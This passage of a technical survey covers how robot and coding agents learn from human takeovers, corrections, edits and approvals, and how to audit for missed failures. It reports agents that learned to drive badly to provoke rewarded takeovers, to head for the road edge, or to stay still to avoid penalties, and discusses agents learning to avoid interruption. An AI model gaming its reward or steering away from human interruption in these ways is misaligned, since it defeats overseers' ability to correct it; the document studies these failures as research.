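| HG-DAgger | Loss: −log π(s, a_H) on corrected steps | Corrective actions are worth copying | Clumsy corrections |
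| Sirius | Loss: −w · log π(s, a), with *w* high for corrections and low just before a takeover | Takeovers separate good data from bad | Clumsy corrections, late takeovers |
| RLIF | Reward: −1 on the step before a takeover, otherwise 0 | People step in when the agent acts badly | Badly timed or missed takeovers |
| PVP | Loss: (Q(s, a_H) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_R) + 1)² on corrected steps | The person's action is better than the agent's | Replacing a good action with a worse one |
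| HIL-SERL | Reward: *r* on every step | Corrections help the agent reach success | Corrections that rarely lead to success |
| Q-OIL | Reward: *r* + *b* on corrected steps, otherwise *r* | Corrections point roughly the right way | Corrections that keep leading away from the goal |

### Copying corrections

HG-DAgger makes the strongest assumption about corrective actions, because it uses every one as a training target, however poor. It uses the timing of takeovers only to build a warning system. The agent consists of several neural networks, and Kelly and colleagues call the spread of their outputs the agent's doubt. They set the warning threshold at the average doubt during the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, cars that started in states above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it. Raising the threshold by a fairly small factor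 made dangerous parts of the road look safe, so a driver who habitually takes over late could make both the warnings and the labels less reliable.

Sirius sorts its data into demonstrations, corrections, the robot's ordinary actions and its actions just before a person takes over. It gives corrections a high weight because they come from situations where the robot needed help. It gives the actions just before a takeover a low weight because the person apparently expected them to fail. Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than with the best earlier methods.

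One reason to give corrections extra weight is that learning values from this data is difficult. The person rescues every run that goes wrong, so all the recorded runs end in success and the learner sees little of failure. But extra weight also increases the influence of bad corrections. If corrections make up a tenth of the data and the weights raise their influence to half of the total, an overseer's habit of steering too far has five times the influence it would otherwise have.

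*ARMADA* (2025) compares Sirius with a system in which the robot detects its own failures. Over three rounds, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points with the newer system and by 8.8 with Sirius. But the newer system needed more help in the first round, which left more room for a reduction.

### Learning from the takeover itself

RLIF relies on people finding it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. The agent uses reinforcement learning to find behaviour that avoids the penalty. Its value estimates include later rewards, so the penalty also counts against the actions that led to it. With a discount of 0.99 per step, an action 40 steps before the penalised one carries about 67% of the penalty if it reliably leads to the takeover. A late takeover can therefore still count against the original mistake, which Sirius would treat as ordinary driving.

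In one simulation, a robot hand had to rotate a pen. When the overseer's own score was about 10 out of 100, agents scored 64 with RLIF and 29 with HG-DAgger. When the overseer scored about 90, agents scored 88 with RLIF and 73 with HG-DAgger. Copying the overseer, as HG-DAgger does, could also work better than RLIF when the overseer was good. For a simulated walking robot with an expert overseer, HG-DAgger with randomly timed takeovers scored 113, compared with 109 for RLIF.

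These overseers performed the task poorly but judged actions well. They usually stepped in when a separate value function rated their own action clearly above the agent's. When they took over at random instead, RLIF's average score on the pen task fell from 78 to 35, below behaviour cloning's 54. Results also worsened when Luo and colleagues made the value function less accurate. With a human operator and a real robot arm, RLIF reached 100% success at inserting a peg after six rounds (about 20 minutes) and 95% at unfolding a cloth after seven.

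PVP learns from both the takeover and the correction by setting the value of the person's action to +1 and the value of the action they rejected to −1. Ordinary value learning, without any task reward, then spreads these values to other steps. In a driving simulator, PVP agents completed 86% of test runs after 14,600 steps of human control. HG-DAgger agents completed 4.5% after 39,000 steps, and agents trained with a reweighting method by Mandlekar and colleagues completed 46.5%. PVP's success rate fell to 22% when it did not spread the values. Peng and colleagues ran the competing human-supervised methods fewer times than PVP, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

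They acknowledge that PVP assumes people always demonstrate desired actions and pay attention throughout. They also derive a limit on how often the shared driving violates the person's intentions during training:

violations per step ≤ κ + ε·ψ,

where κ is the chance that the agent does something undesired without a takeover, ε is the chance that the person's own action is undesired, and ψ is the share of time the person is in control. If these are 1%, 5% and 20%, the limit is 2%. Missed failures count in full, while poor corrections count only while the person is driving. This limit does not cover how the agent will behave once it drives alone.

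With HIL-SERL, the overseer's corrections don't have to be as good, because the agent can eventually learn from the task reward that a correction was poor. But the designer needs a reliable way to detect success, and the agent may need many more attempts before the reward outweighs the influence of the human actions.

### Agents that provoke or avoid takeovers

Before settling on PVP, Peng and colleagues tried a simpler rule that rewarded every human-controlled step with +1. The agent failed to learn the task however much help it received. It learned that driving badly made the person take over, which earned the reward. With a discount of 0.99, permanent human control yields a return of up to 100 under this rule, while driving perfectly without help yields 0. The researchers could not offset this by giving the rejected action a reward of −1, because the simulator never executed that action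 and so produced no next state to learn from.

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) found the same behaviour in a driving method that also learns high values for human actions. The full method penalises takeovers, but less when the agent's action points in a similar direction to the person's. Agents trained this way succeeded in 85% of test runs. Agents trained without the penalty drove straight towards the edge of the road, where the person would take over, and succeeded in only 2%.

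A constant penalty of 1 for every takeover also led to a success rate of 2%, but for the opposite reason. The agent never left its starting point. Huang and colleagues suggest that badly timed takeovers may have disrupted its driving. An agent can also avoid takeovers by doing nothing if the person does not object. The style of supervision mattered too, since success was only 40% when the person took over less often but for longer. These results appear to come from single training runs, but the drops to 2% are large and the two agents failed in clearly different ways.

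*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proposes a condition that excludes both kinds of distortion. An agent is safely interruptible if it learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch more valuable boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it in.

Suppose fetching a box from outside earns 1 point, sorting one indoors earns 0.6, and people interrupt half the trips outside because of rain. A learner that treats interruptions as part of the task values each trip at 0.5 and learns to stay indoors. A safely interruptible learner still values each trip at 1, so it has no reason to avoid places where people interrupt it.

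Some common learning methods already meet the condition. Q-learning estimates the value of an action from its reward plus the value of the best next action, even if a person prevents the robot from taking that next action. A related method, Sarsa, uses the next action that actually happens, so interruptions distort its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by substituting the action the robot's own policy would have chosen. Their proofs also require that interruptions leave the robot enough opportunities to keep trying every action.

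This condition requires a task reward that already describes what people want. Without one, takeovers may be the main evidence about the goal, and an agent that ignored them would have little to learn from. RLIF is designed to teach agents to avoid interruption. HIL-SERL comes closer to meeting the condition because it evaluates human and robot actions with the same task reward.

### How Q-OIL contains its bonus

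Q-OIL also uses the task reward, but tries to learn faster by steering the robot towards corrected actions. Simply adding a bonus for those actions would risk the same failure as the +1 reward. Suppose a good reach for a cup leads to success in 30 steps and a clumsy one leads to success in 50. After the clumsy reach, a person controls the next 20 steps. With a discount of 0.99 per step and a reward of 1 for success, the good reach is worth 0.74 and the clumsy one 0.61.

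Now suppose each corrected step also earns a bonus of 0.025, the value used in the simulations. Once the robot has learned to repeat the corrected actions, a single value estimate includes all 20 bonuses that follow a clumsy reach. After discounting, they add 0.45 to the estimated value of the clumsy reach, even though it was the mistake that caused the takeover. This brings its estimated value to 1.06, higher than that of the good reach.

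Q-OIL prevents this by learning two value estimates, known as critics:

- Q_task(s, a) is trained towards r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)
- Q_opt(s, a) is trained towards r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the robot's policy would choose there, and γ is the discount. The bonus is *b* on corrected steps and zero on others. The second critic guides the robot's behaviour, but both critics use the first to value what happens next. The clumsy reach was the robot's own action, so it gets no bonus and its value stays at 0.61. Each corrected action gets a bonus of 0.025, which does not raise the value of earlier actions.

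The bonus also limits how much a poor correction can mislead the robot. From 50 steps away, a bonus of 0.025 can make a correction look better than an action that is up to four steps faster. A correction that wastes more time than that will look worse than the faster action if the task critic is accurate, which it may not be early in training. Q-OIL also includes a weak copying term, with a weight of 0.1, that can reinforce poor corrections.

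The researchers used a 20-by-20 grid to test whether two critics were necessary. With one critic, the bonus spread to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching its goal. In simulated robot tasks, performance with one critic fell as the bonus grew, but performance with two stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

*Q-OIL* argues that the bonus fades as takeovers become rarer, so it should not distort the final policy. That holds only if the robot later records similar actions without help. If an action appears in the data only as a correction, every example of it carries the bonus, however rare those examples become.

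### Results with people and robots

Four people each supervised six versions of the learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total. Q-OIL outperformed the other methods and needed fewer interventions. HG-DAgger learned something useful, but HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the limit of 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other. Such short runs favour methods that make strong use of each correction, so HIL-SERL and RLIF might still learn with more training.

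One person supervised a real robot arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. The reported success rates were 10–50% higher than with the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

They then used Q-OIL to improve a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The model controlled two arms and had already been trained on demonstrations, and Q-OIL learned small adjustments to the model's actions. The comparison method combined copying with reinforcement learning in the same way but had no bonus, so this test comes closest to isolating the effect of the bonus.

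| Task | Success without bonus | Success with bonus | Human control without bonus | Human control with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% of steps | 18.1% of steps |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% of steps | 10.7% of steps |

The coffee result comes from 10 test attempts per method, so the difference between three successes and seven could easily be chance. The backpack result comes from 30 attempts per method, and the difference is too large to be chance. However, each method appears to have had only one training run per task, and another run might have given a different result.

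### When copying is good enough

The researchers also varied the quality of simulated corrections on three tasks. Q-OIL had its largest lead with the weakest correctors, which were programs that succeeded in only 42–58% of attempts when they performed the tasks alone. With perfect correctors, most methods quickly reached a high success rate, and HG-DAgger was competitive. A designer who has a reliable expert may therefore gain little from Q-OIL's added complexity.

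The choice of simulated overseer also changed the ranking of the methods. HIL-SERL did better when the overseer intervened at random, while HG-DAgger did better when the overseer reacted to the quality of the robot's latest action. Neither of these overseers reproduced the ranking from real people, but the simulated overseer that reacted to stalled progress did.

This may help explain why RLIF performed well in its own simulations but poorly in the later human study. Its simulated overseers judged each action separately, whereas the people in *Q-OIL* tended to respond to a lack of progress. The two studies also used different tasks and training budgets. Sirius, RLIF, PVP and Q-OIL each did best in tests by their own developers, and no independent study has compared all four using a large group of overseers.

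### Corrections in a large robot model

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, combine demonstrations, corrections and reward in a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It then practises a particular task, such as making espresso or assembling boxes, while an expert sometimes takes over. The training method, RECAP, has four steps:

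1. A person marks each run as a success or a failure.
2. A value model learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. Each action gets the label "positive" if it improves on the expected outcome by more than a set threshold, and "negative" otherwise.
4. The robot's policy learns to reproduce both kinds of action together with their labels. When the robot works alone, the system asks for positive actions.

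This lets the policy learn from poor actions without repeating them. But corrections skip the third step, because RECAP labels all of them positive. Amin and colleagues found this useful and consider it reasonable if experts always correct well. They also warn that taking over is disruptive, that even experts cannot guarantee consistent corrections, and that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find alone.

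The human data in *Q-OIL* suggests that the labels could often be wrong, since many corrective actions were apparently no better than the robot's own. Physical Intelligence's trained operators may give better corrections.

Compared with the same model trained on demonstrations alone, practice more than doubled successful tasks per hour for espresso and for folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The main experiments do not isolate how much of this improvement came from corrections. For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 autonomous runs and 360 with takeovers. Output per hour fell after the first round, then reached about twice its starting level after the second.

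Training on reward without corrections also worked well on simpler tasks. Two rounds of autonomous practice increased output by 50% when folding T-shirts and shorts. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position that often caused mistakes. After two rounds of 600 runs, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

Autonomous practice may not be enough for harder tasks. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that adding a robot's own data often brings modest gains that level off or reverse. To measure what corrections contribute, researchers could train three copies of the box-assembly robot for the same number of hours. One would practise alone, one would treat every correction as good, and one would use the value model to label corrections as it labels any other action.

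## Do these errors appear when language-model agents are trained and supervised?

Coverage bias clearly appears in language-model agents. They drift away from the states their teachers visit, and they improve when some of their training starts from states they reached themselves. Much less is known about the errors people make when they correct these agents, because few studies check whether the corrections are right.

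A language-model agent uses tools in a series of steps. A coding agent, for example, reads files, runs commands and edits code until it submits a change. Before each step it takes in the history of the run, including its own earlier text, so a wrong guess at step 5 is still part of its state at step 40, even if the guess hasn't changed the code.

### How coding agents drift from their teachers

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this drift on ten software tasks. The student agents had already learned by behaviour cloning from a stronger teacher model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At each step, a separate model converted the history so far into 4,096 numbers, giving similar histories similar numbers. The researchers used these numbers to calculate how far apart the student's and the teacher's histories were.

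The distance dipped until about step 10, rose sharply until step 30 and then kept rising more slowly. Different samples of the teacher's own runs stayed close together, so longer histories alone do not explain the increase. Differences in style might explain part of it, because the measure does not distinguish different decisions from different phrasings of the same decision.

Their remedy, on-policy expert corrections, puts the teacher into situations that the student has created:

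1. The student begins the task.
2. At a step drawn at random between 0 and 30, the teacher takes over and finishes. Nothing tells the teacher that another model took the earlier steps.
3. The researchers discard the run if the resulting code fails its tests or if the run contains long repetitive loops.
4. The student trains on the teacher's steps only, with its own earlier steps as context.

In one run, the student spent 29 steps failing to locate a bug, and the teacher then found and fixed it. The handover resembles a takeover in HG-DAgger, but its timing is random, so nobody has to notice that the student is in trouble.

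Lauffer and colleagues tested the student models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A 32-billion-parameter student initially solved 31.2%. Training on 3,000 full demonstrations raised this to 36.0%, while training on 2,000 demonstrations and 961 corrected runs raised it to 40.0%. The four-point difference is 20 problems. If the two results were independent, chance alone could produce a difference of about three points. A 7-billion-parameter student also gained more from corrected runs than from demonstrations.

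The quality of the training steps also mattered. When the larger student also trained on its own steps from the corrected runs, it solved only 31.8%, losing almost all the benefit. This change did not affect the smaller student. Keeping the repetitive runs lowered the larger student's score from 40.0% to 36.4%, although they made up less than 4% of the data. All these runs had passed their tests, so passing did not guarantee that their steps were worth copying.

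### DAgger with a model as the teacher

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, mixed the student's and the teacher's actions more finely. At each step, the teacher acted with probability β and the student acted otherwise. The teacher labeled every step, whichever of them acted. β was 1.0 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the remaining three, with 512 tasks per round.

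Even in the last round, the teacher took most of the steps. With β at 0.6, the student takes each step with probability 0.4, so the chance that it takes the next five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Nearly every long run includes some of the student's actions, but few show where the student would end up after many steps alone.

The teacher had 30 billion parameters, and the students had 4 and 8 billion. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified problems they solved, excluding 34 that the researchers could not run. In on-policy distillation, the student completes the whole run itself and the teacher scores its choice of words.

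| Training method | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Copying full demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed at each step | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The demonstration method kept 684 successful runs, while the mixed method started from up to 2,560. But in a separate test with matched amounts of data, the smaller student still reached 26% on a 100-problem subset with mixing and never exceeded 20% with demonstrations.

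A weak student can also learn poorly from the states it reaches on its own. After about 3,000 training samples, on-policy distillation had reached 13% on the same subset, compared with 20% for both methods in which the teacher shared control. Li and colleagues attribute this to early runs in which the student had already gone so far wrong that the teacher was commenting on hopeless situations. Laskey and colleagues suspected a similar problem when human students labelled the runs of a partly trained robot arm.

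In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) deliberately selected the student's failures for correction. Their students write programs that test hardware designs. The method takes the worst of several drafts by the student, has the teacher revise it, and keeps the revision only if a simulator shows that it exercises enough additional parts of the design. A student with 4 billion parameters eventually passed 69.2% of its tasks, 5.3 percentage points more than its teacher. Using the simulator to discard the teacher's poor corrections probably helped, and the method can also train the student on its own successful revisions.

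The teachers in all three studies were other models. They acted or gave labels whenever the method required it, without fatigue or lapses in attention. In two of the studies, tests or a simulator also removed unsuccessful results. The studies therefore isolate coverage bias and do not measure human error.

### Edits and complaints

People usually correct a language-model agent by editing what it wrote, stopping it, refusing a request or complaining afterwards. They rarely take over and choose its next action. Each of these corrections resembles a signal people give to robots, but is ambiguous in some way.

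| Reaction | Closest signal in robot training | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Correction | Whether the person approved of the text they left alone |
| Interruption | Takeover without a corrective action | Whether the agent was wrong, slow or no longer needed |
| Approved or refused request | Acceptability label | Whether the person read the request |
| Complaint | Late acceptability label | Which earlier step caused the problem |

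*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes several ways to learn from an edit. A model can learn to produce the edited text, which amounts to behaviour cloning, or learn only that the edited text is better than the original. According to the paper, copying the edited text can lead to suboptimal behaviour.

Suppose an agent drafts a report of 20 sentences and a person rewrites two of them. Training the agent to imitate the edited report treats the other 18 sentences as if the person had written them, even if the person stopped reading halfway. Training it to prefer the edited report over the draft assumes only that the two changes improved the report. That assumption can still be wrong if the person introduced a mistake.

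*Actionable Feedback* (2026), a paper on clinical documentation, found reasons to be cautious about assuming, as an earlier study had, that every clinician's edit is correct. It also points out that other research on edits used simulated edits that were not based on how people really edit.

Users' complaints in conversation have had mixed value as a training signal. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback followed an unsatisfying answer, so the complaints carried information. Training on the feedback improved scores on MTBench, a test of conversational ability, but not on a harder benchmark. A strong model did not necessarily do better when it used the feedback to rewrite a weaker model's answer than when it answered from scratch, so some of the benefit may have come from the stronger model and not from the user. The method also assumed that each complaint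 was about the latest answer, when it could have been about an earlier one.

### How often people push back on coding agents

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who agreed to have their coding agents' activity logged and published. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, where a turn is all the work the agent does between two user messages. They pushed back after about 46% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

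Language models assigned the pushback labels, after the researchers compared several models with human labellers. The pushback rate also depends on the definition. Baumann and colleagues count a user supplying missing information as a correction. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, does not count information that the agent could not have had. A developer who mentions an undocumented rule about date formats might therefore count as pushing back under the first definition but not the second.

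The dataset may also miss sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, because those logs may never become public. The average success rating of the recorded sessions was 73.2 out of 100, and the researchers calculate that it would be 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero. Training on these logs would give a learner too few examples of the worst failures.

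Whether people keep an agent's code is another possible signal. Developers saved about 59% of the code that agents produced. Deletions were usually real rejections, since 92 of 100 checked did not reappear in any form. Keeping code is harder to interpret. People kept 65.0% of the agents' code when agents wrote nearly all the saved code, and 55.9% when people and agents both contributed. But a scanning tool found about three times as many new security flaws per line when agents wrote nearly all the code. Baumann and colleagues suggest that people may have kept more of this code because they checked it less, although the kinds of project could also have differed.

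### Why people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by their apparent reason, with the company's own model as the judge. About 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In at least 19%, people had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements, so the interruption was not a criticism. A learner like RLIF, which penalises the action before every takeover, would penalise good actions in many of these cases.

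*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similar variety on a much smaller scale. Twenty people each completed 20 tasks with a web-browsing agent, 10 set by the researchers and 10 they chose themselves. On average, participants took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves in the set tasks and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in their own.

People stepped in when the agent clicked on the wrong thing or hit a page it could not operate. Others stepped in over preferences they had never stated, such as a brand of toothpaste. Sometimes they had not thought to state the preference until they saw what the agent was doing. When a preference was unstated, the agent's action was reasonable given its instructions, and the correction is new information about the goal.

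Huq and colleagues divided the participants into four groups by how often and when they intervened. Some rarely intervened, while others waited until late and then finished the task themselves. The researchers trained models that predicted interventions much more accurately than untrained models did, but left out the group that rarely intervened. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model can tell when that group's silence means approval.

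Users' oversight habits also change with experience. Anthropic found that new users automatically approved every Claude Code action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong.

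If that is right, a rise in interruptions can reflect a different way of supervising rather than a worse agent. The rise also reverses the pattern from the simulated tunnels, where novices stepped in sooner than experts, but those novices could not approve each movement in advance. People who find an agent unhelpful may stop using it, which would make the remaining experienced users unrepresentative.

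### What an approval is worth

By default, Claude Code used to ask permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93% and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

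A high approval rate, like silence, is weak evidence, because it can come from a careful person overseeing a good agent or from someone who approves nearly everything. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which requests were bad.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

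These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a learner can infer from an approval. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and that people refuse 13.6% of dangerous requests and 3% of all requests. Out of 100,000 requests, people then approve about 86 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 96,900 safe ones. An approved request therefore has a 0.089% chance of being dangerous, compared with 0.1% before review. If people refuse only 5% of dangerous requests, as they do late in a session, the chance is 0.098%, so an approval gives the learner almost no information about whether a request is safe.

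The calculation combines testers with ordinary users, who may be more careful when their own files are at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic also had a reason to publish unfavourable figures for human review, because it was promoting an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if people refused three times as often, they would approve most dangerous commands.

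People rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its individual requests. A plan takes more thought to judge, but people see fewer plans, and each one shows what the agent is going to do. Some of the rejected plans were probably sound but did not match what the person wanted.

### What differs from robots

Two steering angles are easy to compare, but two pieces of text can look different and do the same thing. For example, two agents may search for a function with different commands that return the same result. Language models are usually trained to predict the teacher's exact words, so the loss counts this harmless difference as an error. Li and colleagues' measure of drift has the same limitation because it compares the probabilities that the two models give to each word. Running tests on the finished code avoids the problem because any wording that works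 will pass, but tests cannot identify which steps were good.

Errors can also take much longer to surface. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace 95 failed runs back to their causes. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and its visible symptom appeared after a further 67% of the run. In a 50-step run, that would put the error at step 9 and the symptom at about step 42. If a person interrupted at step 42, a learner that penalises the 15 steps before an interruption, as Expert Intervention Learning did with its model car, would penalise steps 27 to 41 and count step 9 as approved.

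It is hard to identify the step where a run went wrong, even after the run has ended. Human labellers had marked a decisive mistake in 88 of these runs, and in 37 of them the model placed the origin of the error earlier. The labellers were looking for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while the model was used to find the first step that contributed to it, so the disagreement does not prove the labellers wrong. But in those 37 runs, a learner that treats the marked step as the one bad action would train on a different step depending on whose label it used.

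The third difference is that the overseer sees little of the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which each user message set off an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A user who reads the closing summary and replies "that's fine" may approve ten actions without knowing what they were.

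Agents take about 12 actions per message from users with more expertise, compared with five for novices. The people best able to judge individual steps therefore tend to give a single reaction to more of them.

What the overseer sees also affects when they object. In *SWE-chat*, the step in which Claude Code finishes a plan and asks to begin made up about 0.1% of all actions, but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. People apparently interrupt when they have something readable to judge, which may not be when the agent makes its mistake, for example if the mistake is in the ninth of ten commands. Wang and colleagues found that 72% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, so a person reading every step could have caught many of these errors.

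### Where human evidence is missing

None of these studies compares human demonstrations with human corrections of the same language-model agent, or measures how often the corrections are right. In robotics, *Q-OIL* could score each human action against a reference policy. The usage data from coding agents covers far more people, but it records only what they did, with no reference for judging whether they were right.

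*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) brings together 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from *SWE-chat*, but a log of any size still lacks an independent judgement of whether each user objection was justified. Simulated users do not provide that judgement either. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which tests how web agents handle interruptions, a language model wrote the interruptions so that the combined instructions would still lead to the original correct answer. Those simulated users always know what they want and never object to a good action by mistake.

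The usage data also doesn't show whether experts give better corrections. Anthropic found that sessions by expert users succeeded more often, but its model rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user. The rating therefore already includes the behaviour that a comparison of experts with other users would need to measure.

Lauffer and colleagues suggest that their method could use human experts in place of a stronger model. Researchers could have programmers take over unfinished runs at random steps and also solve the same problems from the beginning, then score both results with hidden tests. That would show how human takeovers compare with human demonstrations as training data. The tests cover only the finished code, so they can't measure the accuracy of a single correction. To measure that, researchers could have an agent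 continue many times from the state just before each correction and from the state just after it, and compare how often it succeeds.

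## How should feedback be collected so that fewer failures are missed?

An overseer should spend part of their time judging randomly chosen steps the agent took. Demonstrations, corrections and requests for help all depend on the overseer reaching a failure, or on a person or program noticing it, so each can keep missing the same kind of failure. However, random checks find few failures per hour, and some errors can be fixed with less effort in other ways.

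### Random audits for coverage bias

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps under supervision and 40 failures escape correction. In a random audit, a person labels 500 randomly chosen steps as acceptable or unacceptable. Each step has a 1 in 20 chance of being chosen, so the audit should find about 2 of the 40 failures, and each one found counts as 20 when estimating the total.

Suppose 40 of an agent's 10,000 steps are uncorrected failures, and an audit checks 500 steps at random. The chance that it finds none of the failures is about 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, so an audit that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. Even with 58 uncorrected failures, about one such audit in 20 would find none. Cutting the 13% to 1% would require auditing about 1,090 steps.

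An audit can find more failures with the same number of labels if it samples risky steps more often. Suppose a risk score, such as the agent's own uncertainty, flags 1,000 of the 10,000 steps, and these include 36 of the 40 failures. If the auditor labels 250 flagged steps and 250 of the other 9,000, the audit should find about 9 failures, compared with about 2 if all 500 steps were chosen uniformly at random. To keep the estimate of total failures right on average, each failure found among the flagged steps counts as 4, and each one found elsewhere counts as 36.

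The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the estimated number of failures. It also shows results for a poor risk score that flags only 4 of the 40 failures.

| Steps audited | Good score (flags 36 failures) | Poor score (flags 4 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 from all steps | 40 ± 28 | 40 ± 28 |
| 250 flagged, 250 others | 40 ± 16 | 40 ± 36 |
| 500 flagged | 36 ± 6 | 4 ± 2 |

With the poor score, an audit of only flagged steps misses 36 failures, and its results would not reveal this, even though it looks the most precise in both columns. The mixed audit has only an 11% chance of finding any of the four failures that the good score missed, compared with 19% for an audit of all steps. A designer who worries most about failures where the agent is confident should label more unflagged steps.

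An auditor's mistakes matter more when failures are rare. An auditor who wrongly rejects 1% of good steps would report about 5 false failures alongside the 2 real ones, raising the estimated number of failures from 40 to 140. A second person could recheck those 7 steps in a few minutes, but would not find failures that the first auditor accepted.

Auditors may prefer to watch whole runs, because a single step is hard to judge out of context. Suppose the 10,000 steps form 100 runs of equal length, and all 40 failures fall in four of them. If auditors watch five runs chosen at random, they see 500 steps but have an 81% chance of missing every failure. Drawing 500 single steps at random and replaying the few seconds before each one would give auditors some context and keep the chance of missing every failure at 13%.

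In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' blind-spot games, collecting feedback on random states gave the best scores. However, a program supplied the labels, so the results do not show how accurately people would judge isolated steps.

### Disturbing the overseer's controls

Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries from small mistakes. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, added noise to the overseer's controls, so that the robot kept drifting slightly off course and the overseer had to bring it back. The method matches the noise to the robot's own errors:

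1. The overseer gives some ordinary demonstrations, and the robot learns a first policy from them.
2. The designer measures how this policy's actions differ from the overseer's in the recorded states.
3. During further demonstrations, the system adds noise with the same pattern, scaled to the error that the designer expects from the final policy.
4. The robot trains on all the demonstrations, using the actions the overseer intended.

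If Σ̂ is the covariance matrix of the policy's errors, the covariance of the noise is

Σ = α / (T · tr(Σ̂)) · Σ̂,

where T is the number of steps, tr(Σ̂) is the average squared error at each step, and α is the total squared error expected over a run. Suppose the first policy's steering is typically 2 degrees off, and the designer expects the squared error to triple once the robot drives alone. The steering noise then has a standard deviation of 2 × √3, or about 3.5 degrees.

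Four people with robotics experience used the method to teach a robot to push household objects aside and reach a mustard bottle. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more under each condition, so every policy learned from 40. The robot succeeded 79% of the time when the last 30 demonstrations were disturbed and 49% when all 40 were ordinary. Doubling α, which increased the noise, gave 72% success, and the researchers suggest that this much noise may have been too hard for people to handle. The theory assumes that the disturbance does not affect how the overseer acts. But drivers may well overcorrect when their controls respond unpredictably. Kelly and colleagues raised this concern when they argued for full takeovers.

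In simulation, the method matched DAgger's final performance on four walking and running robots. On the humanoid, the noise lowered the overseer's reward by only 5% during data collection, while DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less than the overseer. Noise that was not matched to the pattern of the robot's errors worked badly.

This remedy covers only mistakes close to the overseer's route. The noise might push a car towards the kerb, but it would not make an ambulance appear or show what happens after the agent has been making mistakes for a minute.

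### Asking which actions are acceptable

Demonstrating one action doesn't show which other actions the overseer would accept. The overseer could instead mark every acceptable action, such as any steering angle between 5 and 15 degrees to the right. The agent's action would then count as a failure only if it fell outside that range.

The range of acceptable actions can be wide while a gripper moves through open space and narrow while it is grasping an object. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *ThriftyDAgger* that a large difference between two actions may be harmless in the first case but not in the second. The range also stays useful after retraining because it shows whether the agent's new action is acceptable, while a verdict on the old action may not show this.

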